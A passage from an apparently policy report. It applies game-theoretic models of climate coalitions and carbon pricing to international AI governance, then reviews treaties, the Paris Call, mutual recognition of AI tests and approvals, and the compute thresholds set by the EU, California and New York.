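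In each round, the model picks one country at random, with probability proportional to its bargaining power. That country proposes the move it likes best among those that every country needed for the move would accept. It may propose that others form a coalition without it. Countries rule out a move if some of the countries needed for it could make a different move that they all prefer. Heitzig and Kornek look for an equilibrium in which the transition probabilities produced by these choices match what the countries expected.

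### Three countries and the reward for joining late

Their simplest case has three identical countries, A, B and C. Each gets a benefit equal to the total units the three cut, and bears a cost of *q*²/2 for the *q* units it cuts itself.

A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, since the next would cost it more than the 1 it gains. If all three act alone, total cuts are 3 and each country gets 3 − ½ = 2.5. If all three coordinate, they count the benefit to everyone and cut 3 units each, so each gets 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. If only A and B coordinate, they cut 2 units each while C cuts 1. A and B then get 5 − 2 = 3 each, and C gets 5 − ½ = 4.5.

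C already gets as much by staying out as it would in a three-way agreement with equal payoffs, so it has no reason to join on those terms. But A and B can offer it better ones. The three countries' combined payoff is 10.5 if C stays out and 13.5 if it joins. Splitting the extra 3 equally would raise A and B to 4 each and C to 5.5.

| | A | B | C | Total units cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
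| All act separately | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| A and B coordinate, C stays out | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| C joins A and B later | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 9 |
| All coordinate at once | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

C therefore gains by letting the others go first. At *δ* = 0.5, if C expects to join in the next round, it values being the outsider at ½ × 4.5 + ½ × 5.5 = 5, more than the 4.5 it would get from an immediate three-way deal. A and B value their position at only ½ × 3 + ½ × 4 = 3.5.

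When *δ* is below about 0.45, every country proposes that the other two start without it. Whichever country is selected to propose gets its way, and the full coalition forms in two steps. When countries have more foresight (a higher *δ*), waiting is riskier. Suppose A and B have formed a pair. They can get 4 each by admitting C, or they can dissolve the pair, get 2.5 each for one round and then negotiate a three-way deal worth 4.5 each. They value the second option at (1 − *δ*) × 2.5 + *δ* × 4.5, which exceeds 4 when *δ* is above 0.75. C then cannot count on a reward for waiting, and all three coordinate at once. When *δ* is between about 0.45 and 0.75, several equilibria are possible, and which one occurs depends on what the countries expect of one another.

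Holding out changes how the countries divide the gains, but in this model it does not prevent the full coalition. Heitzig and Kornek suggest that some governments now standing back from climate cooperation may also be holding out for a better bargaining position, rather than planning to free-ride forever. That is possible but hard to check, because a government using either strategy looks the same until it joins. While C stays out, the three countries cut 5 units a round instead of 9, a loss that the final payoffs do not show.

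### Six large emitters

Heitzig and Kornek then used published estimates of costs and benefits for China, Europe, the former Soviet Union, India, Japan and the United States. At *δ* = 0.5, if countries can coordinate their caps when they link, all six always end up in one market with the jointly best cap. They have a 35 per cent chance of doing so in one step. Otherwise, one country waits and joins in the second step, on much better terms. The payoffs below are in billions of dollars over a century.

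| Country that joins last | Chance | Its payoff if all join at once | Its payoff if it joins last | China's payoff in that case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 20% | 785 | 1,226 | 374 |
| United States | 20% | 738 | 1,119 | 389 |
| Japan | 15% | 597 | 975 | 395 |
| Former Soviet Union | 10% | 310 | 400 | 464 |

China would get 484 if all six joined at once. China and India expect to sell allowances and prefer an immediate global market, while prospective buyers tend to gain by waiting.

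The outcome is much worse if countries must link first and coordinate caps afterwards. At the same level of farsightedness, a fully coordinated global market forms with a probability of only 35 per cent. Otherwise the process stops with two or more separate markets. It can stop because members set their caps separately between linking and coordinating, and some of them lose during that period. A global market without coordinated caps would raise China's payoff from 94 to 180 and India's from 86 to 217, but reduce Europe's from 394 to 360 and the United States' from 347 to 338. Europe and the United States would accept that loss only if they gave enough weight to later payoffs.

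The figure of 35 per cent appears in both versions because all six link in the first step only if China or India makes the proposal, and the model gives those two countries 35 per cent of the bargaining power. Heitzig and Kornek chose the weights subjectively, as a compromise between population, income, vulnerability to climate change and equal shares, so the percentages are poor forecasts. The contrast between coordinating caps at once and doing so later is more informative, because it remained when they varied costs, vulnerability and bargaining power.

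Existing carbon links are closer to the less promising version, since each partner still sets its own cap, subject only to a minimum standard.

Allowing countries to leave makes the process shorter and more predictable, because countries that can leave do not sign agreements they expect someone to end. With free exit and *δ* = 0.9, the most likely path, with a probability of 75 per cent, is that everyone except India coordinates and India joins next. If agreements are permanent, India and the former Soviet Union instead propose a global market without coordinated caps, in which they do well. Since nobody can leave, this market becomes the starting point for all later bargaining, and agreement on the joint cap may take several more steps.

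Countries in this model never leave an agreement they have signed, and their preferences never change. Ontario, however, left one within months because an election changed what its government wanted. The model's countries also share the same beliefs about costs, benefits and the likely course of events. Heitzig and Kornek leave out tariffs and leakage, and a step in their process could take one year or twenty. Their result shows that free-riding need not prevent a global coalition, but it does not show that one will form soon.

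Dividing the gains may also be harder than they assume. D'Amato and Valentini show that some countries can lose from setting caps jointly even when the group gains overall, and that reallocating allowances is not always enough to persuade them to join. Jakob, Lessmann and Wildgrube (2014) found that an allocation generous enough to get every country to join may conflict with basic ideas of fairness.

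### What carries over to AI

Heitzig and Kornek's hopeful result holds only if admitting another country creates a surplus and existing members can give the newcomer part of it. AI regimes could meet the first condition without trading anything. In the three-country example, the countries have identical costs, so trade saves them nothing, and the whole surplus comes from making 9 units of cuts instead of 3. Governments that benefit from one another's restraint on AI could have a similar surplus, though it would be smaller if some of them see no danger.

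The second condition is harder to meet. C gets 5.5 instead of 4.5 because A and B let it issue extra allowances, which it can sell to them. Licences and safety tests can't be used to pay a country in this way. Members could pay cash or offer access to chips, but they would have to negotiate each payment separately, and voters would see what it cost.

They could also offer the newcomer lighter duties. If C in the example cut only 2 units while A and B each cut 3, C would get 6 and the others 3.5 each, so all three would be better off than with C outside. But total cuts would be 8 instead of 9. For AI, this would mean accepting a weaker safety rule in the country that held out longest.

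Penalizing countries that stay out would reduce the reward for waiting without weakening the rules. Suppose exclusion from A and B's markets lowers C's payoff by 1.5 and doesn't affect A's or B's. C then gets 3 as an outsider, the same as each member, and an equal split of the surplus gives all three 4.5 when C joins. C no longer gains by joining late. Real trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, so the members would have to be large enough, or control something important enough, to make the threat believable.

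Helm's warning about over-issuing also has a parallel in AI regulation. If other countries accept a government's AI approvals, that government can attract developers and investment by granting them easily, while part of any resulting harm falls abroad. In a carbon market, a large seller has some reason to hold back because extra allowances lower the price of all the allowances it sells. Approving one more AI model does not automatically make a regulator's earlier approvals less valuable, so only the risk that partners will stop accepting its approvals would restrain the regulator. This makes it more important for governments to agree on how strict the rules will be before they start recognizing each other's approvals.

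Links might still tighten rules over time without any trade. In *The Dynamics of Linking Permit Markets*, Katinka Holtsmark (not the co-author of the two pessimistic papers) and Midttømme (2015) found that linking can reduce emissions even between identical countries. When one country withholds an allowance, the price rises in every linked market, so energy firms in all of them invest more in renewables. This makes it cheaper for their governments to issue fewer allowances later. Something similar could happen with AI if strict rules in one country led firms to develop better safety tests, which made strict rules cheaper to adopt elsewhere. But the effect in the carbon model spreads across borders through a shared price, which AI regimes that merely recognise each other's tests don't have.

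The number of countries that matter is also smaller for frontier AI than for carbon, which could make holding out less attractive. C gains by waiting because A and B can achieve much without it. With only two countries and the same costs and benefits, each gets 1.5 acting alone and 2 if they coordinate. Neither can benefit from an agreement that others make without it, so each loses 0.5 for every round it waits. If two states hosted nearly all frontier development, they might still argue over the terms, but neither could wait for others to form a coalition and then join it.

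## Negotiating one global instrument

When countries link their regimes one at a time, some can gain by joining late. A single agreement that binds everyone at once would remove that advantage, if governments could agree on its terms. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that governments would agree much more easily if they bargained over one number that applied to all of them.

### How one common price changes the bargaining

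*On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman, 2017) proposes that countries negotiate a minimum carbon price. Each country could reach the minimum through a tax, a trading system or both, and would keep the revenue. A country that had to charge this price alone would want it to be low, because it would pay for all of the resulting emissions cuts and get only part of the benefit. But if every country has to charge it, a higher price also makes the others cut more. Weitzman calls this a "countervailing force" against free-riding.

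The three identical countries from the previous section, which cut 1 unit each when they act alone, show how it works. Suppose they negotiate a price that will bind all three. Whatever price they choose, each makes the same cut *q*, so each gains 3*q* from the total cuts and pays ½*q*² for its own. Its payoff is

3*q* − ½*q*².

Each country's payoff is highest at *q* = 3, where it gets 4.5 instead of the 2.5 it gets when each acts alone. All three therefore ask for a price that makes them cut 3 units each, which is also the best result for the group. Each is willing to cut three times as much as it would alone out of self-interest, because every unit it cuts now comes with two more from the others.

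In Weitzman's general version, the price a country wants is the damage it suffers from one more tonne of emissions, multiplied by the number of tonnes the whole world cuts for each tonne it cuts itself. A country that makes a twentieth of the world's cuts multiplies by 20. This largely solves the problem that small countries have little reason to act alone. A country with 1 per cent of the damage and 1 per cent of the cuts wants the same price as one with 40 per cent of each.

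### Why separate quotas are harder to agree

Suppose the three countries instead negotiate a separate quota for each, and the first draft requires each to cut 3 units. One country asks to cut only 1. If the others' quotas stay the same, its payoff rises from 4.5 to 6.5, while theirs fall to 2.5, which is what they would get with no agreement. Every country has the same reason to ask. Under a common price, a country that successfully argued for the same reduction in its own effort would also reduce the others' effort, and its payoff would fall to 2.5.

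Weitzman also thinks that one price is simpler to negotiate than a long list of quotas. Equal treatment is an obvious starting point, and an equal price is easy to define. Equal quotas per person would force rich countries to buy enormous numbers of allowances from poorer ones, and voters in the rich countries would probably reject those purchases. Under a common price, each government keeps the money it collects.

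He admits that he cannot prove this part of the argument, which he calls a "plausible behavioral conjecture." His main historical example is the Kyoto Protocol, which set national quotas only for richer countries and which the United States refused to ratify. Kyoto is fairly weak evidence against quotas, because it also had no effective way of enforcing them.

The countervailing force doesn't depend on a price. The three identical countries would reach the same result by negotiating a single amount that each had to cut. Carbon negotiators need a price because countries differ too much in size for equal cuts to make sense. Many AI rules already consist of a single number, such as the compute threshold above which a developer must pass an independent safety test. A government that argues for a stricter threshold burdens its own developers but also gains protection from other countries' developers.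 Weitzman's reasoning could therefore apply to an AI agreement that contained no levy.

### When countries see the danger differently

The result is less tidy when countries differ. Weitzman assumes that damage rises in proportion to emissions and that emissions fall in proportion to the price. Country *i*'s preferred price is then

*P*ᵢ = *P*\* × (*d*ᵢ / average *d*) ÷ (*s*ᵢ / average *s*).

Here *P*\* is the price that is best for the world, *d*ᵢ is the damage the country suffers from one more tonne, and *s*ᵢ is how much it cuts when the price rises by one. Countries that suffer more damage want a higher price, and countries that would have to make larger cuts want a lower one.

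Suppose two of the three countries still gain 1 from each unit of cuts, but the third gains 2. Their costs remain the same.

| Common price | Payoff of each less concerned country | Payoff of the more concerned country | Total payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, each acts alone | 3.5 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| 6 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The two less concerned countries want a price of 3, the more concerned one wants 6, and the best price for the group is 4. Weitzman imagines a "World Climate Assembly" that settles such disagreements by majority vote, with votes proportional to population. If the three countries have equal populations, the assembly chooses 3. This is too low, but it delivers most of the possible gain, and every country does better than it would alone.

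The method fails when a country sees no danger. Its *d* is zero, so its preferred price is also zero, no matter how much more effort a higher price would draw from others. If two of the three countries see no danger, the assembly votes for a price of zero. If only one does, the other two can outvote it. But at a price of 3, that country pays 4.5 for something it considers worthless, so it would rather leave. This is a serious problem for AI because governments disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible.

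Strict rules would also burden countries very unevenly. A country with no frontier developers would lose little by voting for them. If votes were allocated by population, the United States would have about 4 per cent of the votes on rules that mainly bound American companies. No American government is likely to accept that. An AI agreement would need the consent of the few states that host frontier development, even if most of the world had already agreed.

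### The problem of enforcement

Weitzman's argument explains what countries would ask for during negotiations, but it gives them much less reason to comply afterwards. Once the other two countries are cutting 3 units each, the third can quietly go back to cutting 1 and raise its payoff from 4.5 to 6.5. To deter this, a penalty would have to reduce its payoff by more than 2, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices.

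Weitzman recognises that some international mechanism must verify what countries do and punish rule-breakers, and he calls it "truly a heroic assumption" that enough countries would give up free-riding. He expects governments to consider such an arrangement only if ordinary people come to see climate change as an approaching catastrophe. An AI treaty might have to wait for a similar change in public opinion, which could come too late if the first clear warning were itself a disaster.

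A government can also apply the agreed price but offset its effect with other policies. It could tax carbon at the minimum rate and then subsidise the firms that pay, much as the governments in Godal and Holtsmark's model undo the effect of a link. With AI, it could require the agreed safety tests but appoint examiners who pass everyone. A common number is easier to negotiate than separate quotas, but inspectors still have to check what each government does with it.

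### Minimum participation clauses

Treaties usually take effect only after a certain number of states have ratified them. A minimum participation clause, which sets that number, can discourage free-riding. Suppose a treaty requires 3 units of cuts from each of three countries and takes effect only if all three join. If they all join, each gets a payoff of 4.5. If one refuses, the treaty does not take effect and that country gets only 2.5. If the treaty needed only two members, the third country could stay out and get 6.5, leaving the members with 2.5 each.

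The clause works only if the countries would give up on coordinating when one of them refuses. If C refuses, A and B still do better by coordinating as a pair, which gives C the same 4.5 it would have got by joining the original treaty. If C expects this, it loses nothing by refusing.

A demanding entry-into-force clause can also keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and still has not entered into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals had a looser clause, which required 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. It took effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after governments adopted it. The protocol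 also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

For frontier AI, an entry-into-force clause based on shares of computation would make more sense than one based on the number of states. For example, a treaty might take effect once its members hosted 90 per cent of the computation used for frontier training. That would ensure high coverage from the first day, but would in practice give the United States, and probably China, a veto.

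### How well treaties have worked

Treaties in general have a discouraging record. In 2022 the Canadian legal scholar Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review titled "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects". Over ten years, they went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. They then combined the results of the 82 better-quality studies. Hoffman described the work for Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy.

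*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments had intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights and other subjects mostly did not. Poirier and Hoffman also compared features that negotiators can choose, and only enforcement mechanisms seemed likely to make treaties more effective. They therefore advise governments to consider such mechanisms for treaties outside trade and finance.

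These findings suggest that an AI treaty without penalties would probably achieve little, but they are weaker evidence that adding trade penalties would make it effective. Trade treaties have an advantage beyond their wording, because each member wants access to the others' markets and can withdraw its own concessions if a partner cheats. A safety treaty could copy the trade penalty, but its members would still have to restrict trade they would otherwise want.

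The review also has gaps, because researchers have measured the effects of very few of the world's more than 250,000 treaties. A treaty that almost every country joins is especially hard to evaluate, because few non-members remain for comparison. A typical treaty may also be a poor guide to one that governments negotiate because they fear a catastrophe.

Slowness is another weakness. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, a study of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, warns that treaty talks are expensive and can fail, and that any benefits come late. The tobacco convention partly avoided this problem by starting with a general framework to which governments could later add detailed protocols. Even so, its protocol on illicit tobacco, adopted in 2012, did not enter into force until 2018. ChatGPT did not exist six years ago, so an AI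 treaty would need a way to update its technical limits without sending every change back to national parliaments.

### The UN's call for a framework

At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that he wants countries to agree on safety measures, standards, ways of testing models and minimum transparency rules. The framework would also provide for independent checks on the most advanced models and help for countries that could not implement these measures alone.

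Guterres did not say that the framework should be a treaty. When he addressed the Security Council the next day, he asked for urgent negotiations on a "legally binding instrument" for autonomous weapons. For frontier AI he asked only for common baselines, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and work towards a framework with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. Countries could therefore meet his deadline with a non-binding document. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

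The UN does have the advantage of broad interest in AI among countries. At this year's General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The UN also held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, and 111 of the countries taking part had never joined an international discussion of AI.

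Many of these countries have little AI industry of their own and would gain a lot if other countries restrained theirs. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a frontier lab should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off access to a lab's models in an emergency. But support from a hundred such countries would add very little coverage. Guterres said that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a small number of companies.

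### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, brings together fewer governments and includes companies. The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training.

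The list of signatories grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI. By the Bridgetown summit, Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

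*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed as of 10 November, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Anthropic and OpenAI did sign, which partly makes up for the American government's absence because their promises cover models built in the United States. But the Call is voluntary and sets no shared limits on risk. Developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they will often decide for themselves what is appropriate. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

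Macron later argued, in his message to the Bridgetown summit, that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to get access to markets. If large economies required this, companies would have much more reason to sign. Those economies would also need to make the commitments more specific, because a regulator could hardly exclude a company for breaking commitments as vague as the current ones.

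These declarations also compete for signatures. On 21 September, leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, but France did not sign the call, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France had its own declaration seven weeks later.

### The Council of Europe's convention

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted a binding AI treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Non-members including the United States, Canada and Japan helped negotiate it. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it when it opened for signature that September, but signing alone does not make its duties binding.

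The convention requires governments to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities directly, but lets each government choose whether to apply the same duties to private companies or deal with them through other measures. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. The convention could therefore leave out much of a frontier developer's most dangerous work.

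The convention's participation clause is weak. It takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and none of the five needs to host a frontier developer. Governments must report to a conference of the parties on how they apply the convention and should settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, but they face no trade penalties for breaking it. The exemptions and low threshold made it easier for very different governments to agree, but they also mean the convention does little about catastrophic risk.

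### A draft treaty to stop frontier training

At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about human extinction from AI. The limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, so it would stop companies from training new frontier models with current methods. Governments would monitor smaller runs down to 10^22 FLOP, keep all but small clusters of AI chips in facilities that inspectors could check, and ban research that might make the limits ineffective.

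The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other countries would join them. Both would have to take part, but the treaty would avoid giving a long list of countries the power to block it. The enforcement terms are far harsher than those of any existing AI agreement. Members could respond to a dangerous project by imposing sanctions or seizing chips and, as a last resort, by sabotaging or attacking its facilities.

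If it worked, the treaty would score very highly on stringency and coverage. It is currently very unlikely to be adopted, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. To join, a government would have to consider the danger great enough to give up the economic and military advantages of better models, and trust inspectors to find hidden training runs.

The threat of force would also work much better against small states than against the two leaders, the United States and China. Neither could easily attack the other's data centres without risking war between nuclear powers, so each would rely mainly on the threat to resume its own training if the other cheated. That threat gives both a reason to comply as long as they fear an unrestrained race, but it is a poor deterrent if either thinks it can secretly get far enough ahead to win.

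## Recognising AI licences, tests and compute reports across borders

Governments can accept one another's regulatory work without first negotiating a treaty that binds everyone. A government could accept a foreign laboratory's test of an AI model, a foreign regulator's approval, or another country's law in place of its own. Suppose a developer in country A wants to release a model in country B, where the law requires evidence that the model will not help people build biological weapons. B's risks depend on whether it accepts a test, an approval or a law from A.

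| What B accepts | What B still decides | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's test result | Whether the result is good enough for release | The laboratory ran the test badly or tested a different version |
| A's approval | Whether to keep accepting A's approvals | A approves models that B would have refused |
| A's law | Whether A's law is still as strict as its own | A stops enforcing the law |

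### Accepting a test result

The two governments must first agree on which laboratories to trust. Each usually chooses laboratories that an accreditation body has inspected, and the other agrees to accept their reports. A developer then applies to a laboratory in country A, which tests the model against country B's requirements. B's regulator reads the report and makes its own decision. Later it can repeat some of the tests and check whether incidents in its market match the reports' predictions. If one laboratory proves unreliable, B can reject its reports and still accept those of other laboratories in A.

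Recognising another country's test results works best for products that stay the same. A machine tool that passed in March is normally unchanged in June, but an AI developer may have retrained its model or given it access to new tools by then. The test report therefore has to identify the exact version, and the two governments need a rule on which changes require a new test. Otherwise one government may rely on an accurate report about a model that nobody uses any more.

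### Accepting an approval

Here the developer applies to A's regulator, which examines the model under A's rules. If the regulator approves the model, the developer registers the approval in B. B's regulator checks that the approval is genuine and covers the right model, but does not examine the model again. From then on, B's regulator depends on A to report incidents and any withdrawal of the approval.

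If country B agrees to accept country A's approvals, it also accepts A's judgement about how much risk is tolerable. Suppose A's tests show that a model gives useful weapons advice in 2 of every 100 attempts. A allows up to 5, while B allows no more than 1. B would have to admit the model or invoke an exception. If it had agreed to accept only A's test results, it could use them to refuse the model.

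Recognition agreements usually let a government block a product it considers dangerous. But blocking a model is hard once B's hospitals and companies depend on it. Suspending all of A's approvals would be harder still, because it would also affect developers whose models were safe. B's right to suspend is therefore most useful before a model has many users, when B has the least evidence of how it behaves.

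### Accepting another government's law

If one jurisdiction treats another's law as equivalent to its own, a developer that obeys the other's law satisfies both. California's SB 53 contains a full procedure for this, but only for federal rules. The procedure applies only to incident reporting, according to the statute's text as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), although the Brookings account cited earlier makes it sound broader. A developer that used the procedure would still have to publish its safety framework and transparency reports under California law.

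California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standards, and California treats it as compliant for as long as it follows them. The office must revoke the designation if the federal standards no longer qualify.

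The statute also deals with the risk that the other government stops enforcing its law. A developer that breaks the designated federal standard also breaks California law, so the state can seek a penalty from a large developer even if the federal government does nothing. Guidance documents can qualify too, so California could designate voluntary federal guidance, which would then bind any developer that had opted to follow it.

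California could still lose information, because the federal standard does not have to require reports to the state. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act avoids this problem for New York. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer that uses the federal route to send New York a copy of each incident report when it files with the federal authorities.

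Neither state can designate a foreign law in this way, so an incident report to the EU would not count in California or New York. The state laws also may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI. If either law ceased to apply, a foreign government that had recognised it would have to find a replacement.

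### Article 39 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides for one narrow form of recognition. Under Article 39, an assessor from outside the EU may do the work of a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law. The assessor's country must have an agreement with the EU, and the assessor must meet the requirements for European notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance (European Commission, *Article 39*). The provision has applied since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 39*).

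A Canadian assessor working under Article 39 would check products in Canada against EU requirements. The EU would trust Canadian assessors, but it would not accept Canadian law or approvals.

The European Commission's *Recital 127* says the Commission should actively explore ways to recognise foreign assessments and should pursue agreements with other countries. A recital explains the purpose of an EU law but does not create a duty, so the Commission does not break the law by having no such agreements.

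No agreement appears to use Article 39 yet. Canada has come closest. In December 2025, it and the EU planned "exploratory talks towards the potential future mutual recognition" of assessments for AI-enabled products, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). They could extend the existing conformity assessment protocol in their trade agreement to AI, but they had not committed to negotiating an extension.

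An agreement would also leave out most of what worries people about frontier AI. The AI Act requires conformity assessments only for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers of high-risk systems for education, employment and law enforcement check their own compliance instead of using an outside assessor. Article 39 therefore matters mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside assessment, including certain machines and medical devices.

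The high-risk duties have not started either. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

General-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, come under a separate chapter of the Act. Their developers must document them, and developers of the most capable ones must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office supervises these duties, and no notified body certifies the models. A notified body might assess a medical device built on a frontier model, but its certificate would not show that the model's developer had met these duties. An Article 39 agreement would therefore not let a foreign regulator's approval of a frontier model count in the EU.

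### What the Swiss–EU agreement achieved

Older agreements on ordinary products better show what recognition can do. Switzerland and the EU recognise each other's conformity assessments in 20 product sectors, which account for 76 per cent of Swiss industrial exports to the EU. A Swiss company can have a machine assessed once at home and sell it in both markets, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). Unlike an American competitor, it does not have to appoint an importer or representative in the EU or put that firm's contact details on its products.

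The 76 per cent figure measures how much trade the agreement covers, but not how much it created. Most of those exports would probably happen without it, since American companies also sell machines in Europe. The Swiss government supports the agreement and describes the savings without measuring their effect on trade.

The clearest evidence comes from medical devices, where the agreement between the EU and Switzerland has partly stopped working. The two sides have to update it whenever product rules change, and the EU has refused to do so since May 2021 because of a dispute over their wider institutional relationship, not over the competence of Swiss assessors. Swiss authorities no longer take part in the EU's market surveillance of these devices, so they find it harder to get information about unsafe ones. A partner can therefore lose both recognition and safety information for reasons unrelated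 to safety.

A new package would require Switzerland to keep its rules in line with EU law in the areas the agreement covers, and would let an arbitration panel settle disputes. Like the UK in its carbon-market link with the EU, Switzerland would get more secure access by following rules that the EU writes.

AI could open another gap. PPC Land's *Switzerland releases AI regulation report with three governance approaches* reports that the agreement does not cover the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Swiss products with high-risk AI components in 12 of the agreement's sectors would therefore need a second assessment by a body in the EU. To avoid this, Switzerland would have to adapt its product rules to the AI Act. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), alignment with the Act was one of three options, and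 was expected to ease access to the EU market but also bring a high level of regulation at home.

### What national AI institutes have done together

Frontier AI has no equivalent of these product-testing agreements, but government institutes have started to develop common tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have published three joint exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no later published exercise and noted that the United States did not take part in the third.

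The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. One group, led by Singapore, examined fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, using about 1,500 tasks. Another, led by the UK, examined hacking skills. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the institutes mainly wanted to improve their methods. The exercise therefore did not test whether they could accept one another's verdicts.

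The results show why a regulator should be careful with a score from abroad. The institutes used AI models to judge whether the agents had behaved safely, and compared those judgements with human ones. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one AI judge differed from the humans in about 23 per cent of cases and another in about 28 per cent. The AI judges were more lenient than the humans in most languages.

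Test settings also affected the results. One model became less accurate at hacking tasks when testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other barely changed. Testers also found software faults in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed. A low score could therefore mean that a model lacked dangerous skills, or only that the test environment had hindered it. A regulator would need the detailed records to tell which.

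Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the published reports do not show it running a model in any exercise. They do not show Canada, a much richer country, running one either. The reports do not make clear whether the two countries could have run the models themselves. An institute that has only translated tasks or checked results may be unable to repeat a partner's test, which leaves it little choice but to trust the partner.

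The network has since worked to make results easier to compare. In 2026 it completed its first guide to good practice, which covers how testers should choose benchmarks, set up models, score answers and keep logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If the institutes wrote such methods into their countries' rules, they would have a common standard. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that developers would welcome this, because they do not want to provide access in many different ways or wait through repeated tests that produce the same evidence.

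But the guide does not oblige a regulator to accept anyone's results, and the institutes' work so far is only preparation for recognising tests. The members also still have separate interests, and the American institute intends to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026).

### Compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York

A government could also accept a report that a developer has already filed in another country. This is easiest when both countries require reports on the same models, but their compute thresholds often differ.

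| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training computation | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| Effect of crossing it | The EU presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities | The model is a "frontier model" | The model is a "frontier model" |
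| Annual revenue above which further duties apply | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start of these duties | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's compute threshold is more flexible than those in California and New York. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has comparable capabilities. In California and New York, the threshold is part of the definition of a covered model, so a model trained with less compute falls outside the law however capable it is.

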